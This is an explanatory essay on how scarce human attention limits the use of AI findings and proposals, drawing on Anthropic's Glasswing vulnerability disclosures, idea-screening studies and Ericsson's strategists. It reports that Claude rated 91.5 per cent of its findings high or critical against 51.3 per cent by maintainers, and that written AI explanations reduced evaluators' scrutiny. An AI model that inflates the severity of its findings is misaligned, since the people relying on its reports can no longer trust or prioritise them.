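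Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and the post launched OSS Scanner to get around this. Enrolled projects receive reports directly from the model. According to its page, *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. In an article also called *OSS Scanner*, Cornelißen (2026) argued that the service solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have the time.

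The firms rejected just 6 per cent of the reports they reviewed, but review can also catch duplicates. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard shows only 3,225. In *About this dashboard*, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had stopped counting duplicates of its other findings, of which there were many, and some reports that it had withdrawn. Roughly a third of the unreviewed reports may therefore have been duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers may have spent time discovering this.

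### The dispute over the ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the figures for 8 September and 2 November. Total findings had risen from 26,153 to 37,966, but the number marked fixed had risen only from 202 to 217. Garrity thought this looked like a staggering failure.

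The numbers are right, but the ledger's count of 217 is a poor measure of how many flaws people have fixed. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and it stood at 629 on the same day. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed this mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Over the two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low, since it lists 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of flaws that the ledger marks as fixed.

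The share of reports that lead to a fix has also risen. It was 6 per cent when the dashboard opened in May, with 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and 12 per cent in November. Some of the rise comes from removing duplicates from the total, and 12 per cent is still low.

VulnCheck also pointed to duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600. The ledger uses "duplicate" for two of Anthropic's own findings that describe the same bug, but Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report waits. He had better evidence in September, when he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Outsiders do find the same flaws, and etn.se's *New problem* describes maintainers receiving an identical report several days running.

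Anthropic's favourable figures need as much caution as VulnCheck's unfavourable ones. Firms have reviewed 17 per cent of the findings, and 94 per cent of those proved real. But Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The 94 per cent also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Because Claude overrates so many findings, its ratings are not much help in deciding which ones people should read first.

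VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. This may mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them. The 442 were about 0.5 per cent of all CVEs published in the year, but that share is a poor measure of the whole project. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find flaws in their own products and patch them quietly, and those fixes never appear in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

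### What the findings were waiting for

The roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or forwarded are the clearest case of attention running short. Poor information is a less likely explanation, given how many of the reviewed findings were real. It is harder to say whether the backlog was a failure. Anthropic decides how much Claude scans and how many firms to hire, and it kept scanning when the firms were already far behind. An unreviewed candidate costs little to store, and a better model may be able to check it later, but an attacker with similar tools could find the same flaw in the meantime.

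Other findings had received attention but had not reached the maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet reported, because they lack the capacity. The table implies that there are at most about 4,100 of these, including some duplicates. The maintainers could not have neglected information that nobody had sent them, and giving them more time would not have helped. Some of the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic considers how many reports a project already has before sending more.

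Maintainers had not acknowledged about 1,450 of the reports they received, and had acknowledged at least 3,000 more without fixing the flaws. The reasons vary. Some reports were recent, and some fixes were probably waiting for the next scheduled release. Some maintainers will have read a report and decided, as curl's often did, that the problem was trivial. Others refuse to read reports produced with AI. Catanzaro describes GNOME maintainers who prohibit AI-generated text in bug reports, and objects that they might as well ban vulnerability reports altogether, since nearly all such reports now involve AI. Overwork may have prompted such a policy, but a lighter workload would not necessarily change it.

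Maintainers usually give understaffing as the explanation, and Stenberg's slides describe open-source projects in general as understaffed, underfunded and overworked. Understaffing is consistent with the attention-based explanation because it makes attention scarce, but it also limits what better organisation can achieve. A project with one volunteer may not get through its reports even if they are in an ideal order. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic has offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. Those credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for a maintainer's time to read them.

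However, the number of reports per project does not fully explain how many flaws get fixed. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-based search for flaws, which had reported 120 findings to 15 projects, an average of eight each. Maintainers had fixed 80 per cent of them. He credits his team's practice of verifying every finding and attaching evidence before a maintainer sees it. He has an interest in saying so, and his projects may have had more active maintainers or more time to respond. Still, the results were very different even though projects received similar numbers of reports. If checking is the reason, part of the apparent shortage of maintainers' attention arises because senders leave the checking to them.

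When a company owns its software, the people who find flaws are less separate from the people who fix them. For spring 2026, Stenberg's slides listed 167 security flaws that Microsoft had fixed, close to a record, and at least 450 that Oracle had dealt with. Maintainers of the 680 projects that received Anthropic's reports had fixed 629 of the reported flaws by November. The comparison is rough because a count of fixes doesn't show how many findings were still waiting, how serious the fixed flaws were, or how many of them AI had found. But Microsoft employs the people who review its code and sets its own release dates, so it can move engineers to a backlog when it chooses, which a volunteer project usually can't do.

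## Choosing a remedy

A remedy that works on one fault may do nothing for another. Moving engineers to a backlog of security flaws, as Microsoft can, helps only if a shortage of engineers was delaying the fixes. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's ideas become much more varied when it is asked to sketch some and then make them bolder and more distinct. The same instruction has almost no effect on people, who find it hard to leave a line of thought once they have started on it.

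The example comes from what is called a human bottleneck framework. It follows a new product from the first ideas to the market, identifying the human limits that hold up each stage and whether AI eases or worsens them. The framework organises other researchers' findings and is not itself a tested theory. It is useful here because it starts with the limit and then considers the tool.

| Remedy | Fault it treats | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
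|---|---|---|---|
| Limit intake | Far more arrives than people can assess, and much of it is poor or repetitive | Some good items never arrive | Excluded matters return through private conversations or as emergencies |
| Add evaluators | Good items wait for someone qualified to read them | Salaries, training and time spent reaching agreement | The queue shrinks, but the same kinds of item still win |
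| Screen | People have no good way to decide what to read first | Good items that score badly go unread | Rejected items, read at random, prove as good as selected ones |
| Open a dedicated channel | Information has no route to anyone who can act on it | Time taken from other meetings | The channel meets regularly, but no decision changes |
| Change what is valued | People understand the item but have a reason to ignore or hide it | Other goals suffer, and people learn to satisfy the new measure | The reported figures improve, but the product doesn't |
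| Let machines evaluate | Many items need the same check, and someone can verify the answers | Building the check and auditing it | People approve whatever the machine recommends, or it refers more cases than they can handle |

### Fewer items or more people

Limiting intake is usually the quickest remedy to try. Laamanen (2019) cites research in which private equity investments did worse, and companies managed strategic issues less well, when the demands on managers' attention exceeded their capacity. These are associations, and a firm in trouble may have more issues to deal with, but they give some reason to expect that giving managers less to attend to would help.

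Somebody still has to choose what goes on the shorter list. If the bicycle company tells its AI system to send only its best 40 ideas, the system has to rank them, and the company never sees the rest. A quota of three ideas per department avoids that ranking, but gives a department with ten good ideas the same number of places as a department with none.

Adding evaluators gives each person less to read without reducing the supply of ideas. This may change which ideas they choose as well as how many they review. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Criscuolo and colleagues, in which evaluators with a high workload were less likely to favour very novel ideas. However, new members of a panel learn its unwritten standards by watching which ideas succeed, so a panel expanded from six to twelve may work faster but still reject the same ideas after a year.

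### Screening 74,000 contest entries

Some of the best evidence on screening comes from a platform that runs idea contests for major advertisers. Experts rate the entries, and each contest's sponsor picks finalists from those that seem promising. *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* (Yang, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 74,436 ideas from 153 contests, or nearly 500 per contest. It combines a language model's ratings with a machine-learning model trained on the experts' past ratings and the sponsors' final choices.

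Without such a model, the platform could sort the ideas by average expert score and work down the list. De Freitas and colleagues report that the combined model would have found every sponsor's finalists with 28.4 per cent fewer reviews. If a contest's lowest-ranked finalist was 200th by average score, for example, the same reduction would move it up to about 143rd.

Most of the gain came from giving the experts' ratings different weights. Suppose one expert's ratings usually agree with the sponsor's choices and another's rarely do. The first expert rates idea A 5 and idea B 3, while the second rates them 2 and 5. Idea B wins on a simple average, by 4 to 3.5. If the first expert's rating counts for 80 per cent of the score, idea A wins by 4.4 to 3.4, without anyone rereading either idea.

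Yang and colleagues attribute 3.8 per cent of the reduction to the language model's ratings. This could mean 3.8 of the 28.4 percentage points or 3.8 per cent of them (about one point), but the contribution is small either way. A company that has kept its experts' past ratings could therefore get most of the benefit without a language model.

The language model made more difference to the number of experts needed. With it, five of the ten experts became redundant, compared with three when the researchers used machine learning alone. But the experts it imitated best were not necessarily the worst judges. A company that dismissed everyone the model could imitate might lose some of its better judges, along with the new ratings needed to keep the model up to date.

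The figure of 28.4 per cent also relies on knowing which ideas became finalists. In a new contest, the platform has to decide how far down the list to read before the sponsor has chosen any finalists, and if it stops too early it will miss one. The study also measured how efficiently a screen can find the ideas sponsors would have picked anyway, which may not be the ones that would have sold most.

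### How a screen repeats past neglect

A screen trained on past choices also learns to pass over what the organisation used to ignore. Suppose the bicycle company trains one on five years of committee decisions. The committee approved 60 of 200 proposals for lighter frames, and two of 200 for services such as hourly rental. The screen therefore learns to give a frame proposal a 30 per cent chance of approval and a service proposal a 1 per cent chance. When the company asks for the 40 most promising proposals out of 500, all 40 may well be for lighter frames.

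The committee may have had good reasons for rejecting the service proposals, or most of the proposals may have arrived in crowded months, when organisations are especially likely to pass over unfamiliar suggestions, as Piezunka and Dahlander found. The records show a rejection in both cases, so the screen can't distinguish a bad idea from one that nobody had time to consider. Once the screen is running, people see hardly any service proposals and so approve hardly any, and next year's training data will make services look even less promising.

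De Freitas and colleagues call the human version of this problem shared mental model lock-in. A panel can at least gain a member who disagrees. Once a model has learned the panel's habits, they are harder to notice because a score looks impartial, and the model applies them to every decision.

Their main remedy is to train the screen on what happened after launch, such as sales, instead of on the panel's decisions. This works only for ideas that the company tried. The company has no sales figures for the rental scheme it turned down, so the screen would still have little data on services.

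A company can get some of the missing evidence by reading a few randomly chosen rejected proposals each month. If the screen rejects 460 a month and the engineers read five of them, they will have read 60 after a year. If none of the 60 is good, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the rejects are worth having. But 5 per cent of 460 is 23 proposals a month, so this check will catch a very bad screen and may miss a mediocre one.

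### Ericsson's lost channels

Better ranking does not help information that has no route to a decision. At Ericsson, a group of strategists lost most of their routes to decisions in 2017. *Bending the pipes* (Plotnikova, Pandza and Whittington, 2023) follows them for several years, drawing on Plotnikova's 18 months working in the group, 35 interviews, notes from meetings and more than 100 internal documents.

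The strategy group had about 30 members. It ran an annual planning cycle, jointly chaired a council on issues that affected several business units, and organised a yearly conference for strategists. In 2017 a new chief executive and top team centralised the process. An adviser to the chief executive said that everybody used to bring their top three questions, which made a list of 100, and that the executive team did not work that way. One strategist said that the chief executive "doesn't want us to discuss; he wants us to act".

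Cutting the channels was therefore a way for the executives to limit how much they had to take in. The number of strategists across the company fell from around 100 to 45. The strategy group shrank to about 15 people and became part of a single business unit, whose head mostly wanted help with that unit's concerns. There was no longer an obvious place to raise issues that affected several units, and members of the group said they did not know what happened in the meetings where executives now discussed those issues.

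The strategists tried two approaches. One was to create new channels out of old ones. They used software to collect ideas about trends from staff across the company, with votes, badges and small prizes to encourage participation. But senior decision-makers did not accept the crowdsourcing project meant to identify new areas for growth. The strategists had given employees a way to contribute, but nobody had agreed to use the results.

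The other approach was to revive old channels where executives were already paying attention. The strategists learned that a separate technology strategy group met the executives four times a year, so they offered to add market analysis to its work. The two groups went on to lead Vision 2030, a project on future growth that top managers strongly supported. This gave the strategists a reason to bring back their conference and some of their earlier analyses. By the end of 2020, the strategists' group was independent again and had direct access to top managers.

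The contrast suggests that someone opening a channel should work backwards from the person who will make the decision. However, this evidence comes from one company, and Plotnikova and colleagues judged success by whether the strategists regained their influence, relying largely on the strategists' own accounts. They did not show that Ericsson chose better strategies as a result. The executives who had wanted a shorter list might have said that the shorter list was itself a remedy and that the strategists were undoing it.

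A channel can also be temporary. Love's *Attentional Control Systems for Emergent Strategic Issues in the Post-Chandlerian World* addresses the difficulty that companies with separate divisions have with sudden changes and with strategic issues that can emerge anywhere. According to Joseph and colleagues' summary, it proposes that firms should direct attention through channels devoted to particular issues, with roles and methods of control suited to them. At the bicycle company, the connector's designer, a buyer and a customer-service agent could meet weekly about motors that cut out in the rain, until they fixed the fault or ruled it out.

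Love's article is conceptual, so it gives reasons to expect better attention but no measured comparison with ordinary meetings. If each issue takes five people two hours a week, ten open issues take 100 person-hours a week. The people who understand several of the issues will spend much of their week in meetings, so each such channel needs a closing date.

### Changing what people value

More time to read and better routes for passing information on achieve little when people dislike what they are reading or expect to suffer for sharing it. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people who said they wanted creative ideas still associated novelty with impracticality. AI can add another bias because its proposals are fluent and well organised, and evaluators may mistake this polish for quality. De Freitas and colleagues suggest rewriting every proposal in the same plain format and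 hiding whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The order of the questions can matter too. In a 2026 study by Grumbach and colleagues, evaluators who assessed feasibility before novelty selected ideas that were more innovative on average but less varied. Those who assessed novelty first selected ideas that were less innovative on average but more varied. A company that needs one dependable connector seal should therefore probably ask about feasibility first, while a company hoping for one exceptional invention might ask about novelty first and accept a lower average to get more variety.

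The framework's remedy for fear of speaking is to have people develop ideas privately and submit them to an anonymous pool before any group discussion. This might have led Nokia's middle managers to report some of the bad news. But if senior staff dominate the discussion that follows, people will still be afraid to speak at that stage. Anonymity also hides useful evidence, such as the courier's long experience with the company's bicycles.

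Rewards are a less precise remedy. If the bicycle company pays agents for each design fault they pass on, it will receive more reports of real faults, but also more reports of things that are not faults, as the curl project did when it paid for vulnerability reports. Paying only for confirmed faults reduces this problem, but engineers still have to check the reports.

### The case for AI as a relief

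Ocasio himself sees AI partly as an answer to the shortage of attention. *Artificial intelligence in adaptive strategy creation and implementation* (Laamanen, Weiser and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, examines companies that train their own AI systems on internal data and use them to make and carry out strategy. He and his three co-authors expect three benefits. The systems can widen the range of developments inside and outside the company that managers attend to. They can make strategy more transparent and involve more people in it. They can also monitor progress in real time, so that managers learn sooner how a decision is working out.

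All three would have helped the bicycle company. A system that read every message could have connected the courier's remark with wet weather in November, shown it to the designer directly, and reported in January that customers who had received the leaflet were still losing power. The article derives these expected benefits theoretically, from the attention-based view, and also discusses the challenges of using AI in this way.

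*Attentional Control* (Ocasio, 2025) gives algorithms a larger place in the theory, listing them with institutions, organisational structures and processes, and managers as things that direct attention from above. This claim is also theoretical, but if a model does direct attention as an agenda does, somebody in the company should be responsible for the model, as somebody is for the agenda. A company would not let an outsider rearrange the board's agenda without telling anyone, yet it may let a supplier update the model that selects which proposals the board will see.

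*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested one part of the case for AI in a field experiment. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw its recommendations, and some also saw written reasons for them. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it.

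People complied more with the AI's recommendations when these came with written reasons, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. However, De Freitas and colleagues, who summarise a 2026 version of the study, report that only the recommendations without reasons improved on the decisions of people working alone. They also report that evaluators who saw reasons looked less closely at the submissions and were less likely to overrule the AI when they should have. The effect was strongest in borderline cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

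An AI recommendation can therefore both save attention and improve decisions. Explanations, however, seem to save attention by replacing the reading that would have caught a mistake. Having evaluators record their own view before they see an explanation is a sensible precaution, though it uses up some of the time saved.

### Conditions lost on the way to approval

Summaries also save attention, but Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that they can lose the part of an analysis that matters most. An analyst might report that a new seal will keep water out as long as the temperature stays above minus ten. An AI system summarises the report accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the seal for sale in Norway. Nobody has made an obvious error, but the temperature condition has disappeared. Hill calls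 this qualification attrition.

A one-page summary can keep every important condition. Longer briefings would take more attention and could still leave readers unaware of the condition on which everything depends. A separate list of conditions that nobody may shorten would take less attention.

Hill argues that AI can produce and recombine such documents faster and in larger numbers, not that the problem began with AI. The argument is theoretical, but an organisation could test it by choosing twenty recent approvals, finding the most important condition in each original analysis, and asking the executives who approved them to name it. If they usually can, the summaries are working.

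### Values built into the model

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) discusses recommendations that a model hardly ever makes. Companies that sell AI models train them to follow values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. The customer can change the prompt but usually can't change this training. Park calls the range of recommendations that remain possible the behavioural feasible set.

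In Park's model, an AI system that is choosing between two options favours one of them with probability p₀ when the question is neutral. Changing the context can move that probability, but only by a limited amount, κ, which depends mainly on the vendor's training. Bringing the system to the point of indifference, where a reversal becomes possible, requires

κ ≥ ½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

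If the system normally favours an option 90 per cent of the time, κ has to be at least 0.51. This minimum rises to 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. A customer with a good reason to want the other option may therefore find that no prompt will produce it.

Park tested this with 20 business scenarios, each with two options, and with tasks that involved ranking the interests of different groups. Park used versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and compared Llama before and after alignment. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when there were legitimate reasons in the context to do so. The commercial models were at least as rigid. Alignment also changed which groups' interests were ranked first.

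The comparison is direct for Llama but indirect for the commercial models, because Park could not examine their unaligned versions. Customers should also sometimes want rigidity. A model that will never recommend hiding a brake defect, whatever the commercial pressure, is better for having a smaller feasible set. The constraint probably matters little in choosing a connector seal, and more when employees' interests conflict with those of customers or shareholders. A company can test for it by reversing its stated priorities and checking whether the model's ranking changes, then trying the same question on another vendor's model.

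### When evaluation becomes cheap

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers whether the shortage of evaluators might end if machines can evaluate proposals as easily as they produce them. Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI built to make quick, structured decisions inside other software. The name refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use.

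Hill suggests that evaluation may behave similarly. Suppose a company's staff check 1,000 of its 10,000 warranty claims. The company then buys a system that checks all 10,000 and refers the doubtful ones to people. If 5 per cent are doubtful, the staff have 500 claims to check, half as many as before. If 15 per cent are doubtful, they have 1,500, so the company will catch more bad claims but its staff will have more work.

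Checking an item against a criterion is also only part of a decision. Somebody has to decide whether the criterion is right and the evidence is good enough, and somebody needs authority to commit the company's money. Hill argues that these activities won't necessarily become cheaper as fast as evaluation does. Hill also cites a 2026 study by Kohli, in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

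Kohli's result was measured on particular tasks. The rest, including the prediction that companies will use more evaluation as it gets cheaper, is a hypothesis, and Hill presents it as one. Evidence and authority are both scarce, but evidence could become much cheaper where AI systems can run simulations or experiments instead of judging a written description. Authority is scarce because organisations choose to hold a few people responsible, and a better model does not change that unless they give it some of the authority.

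### Five hundred proposals a month

Suppose the bicycle company's AI system now proposes 500 product improvements a month. Assessing a proposal properly takes three hours, and the engineers have 120 hours a month, so they can assess 40. Assessing all 500 would take 1,500 hours and cost £75,000 at £50 an hour. Any proposal that concerns a possible injury goes straight to the chief engineer, because it needs an answer whatever its rank.

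In the first month, the engineers review 40 proposals chosen at random and find two worth adopting. This suggests that the full 500 contain about 25, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to 85. If they told the system to produce only 40 proposals, of the same average quality, they would still find about two a month and leave none unreviewed. Another 120 hours of review would cost £6,000 and find about two more, at £3,000 each.

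They decide to try a screen before hiring anyone. Nobody knows yet how closely its scores match the proposals' quality, so for three months they assess the 20 proposals with the highest scores and 20 chosen at random from the rest. A colleague puts all 40 into the same format and shuffles them so the engineers can't tell which are which. The engineers see the scores and AI-written reasons only after recording their own verdicts.

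By the end, they have assessed 60 proposals of each kind. Fifteen of the high-scoring proposals and three of the random ones were worth adopting, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. If the engineers now filled 36 of their 40 places with high-scoring proposals and four with random picks, they might find eight good proposals a month instead of two. Hiring would also look more attractive, because if the next 40 proposals on the list contained five good ones, each would cost £1,200 to find.

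But the factory can introduce only three design changes a month. Eight approvals a month would add five proposals to a new queue each month, much as confirmed flaws waited for fixes in Project Glasswing. A new evaluator would make the queue grow faster. The engineers therefore assess only the top 20 proposals and four picked at random. They still expect to find about five good ones, from which they choose the best three, and they spend the 48 hours saved on getting those three into production.

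The random picks stay because the screen may be missing a kind of proposal that the engineers have never learned to value. With only four picks a month, it would take a long time to notice this, so the engineers also record the type of each one and review the pattern once a year. If the trial had found three good proposals in each group of 60, the right choice would have been to drop the screen, ask the AI system for 40 proposals a month, and work on improving them.
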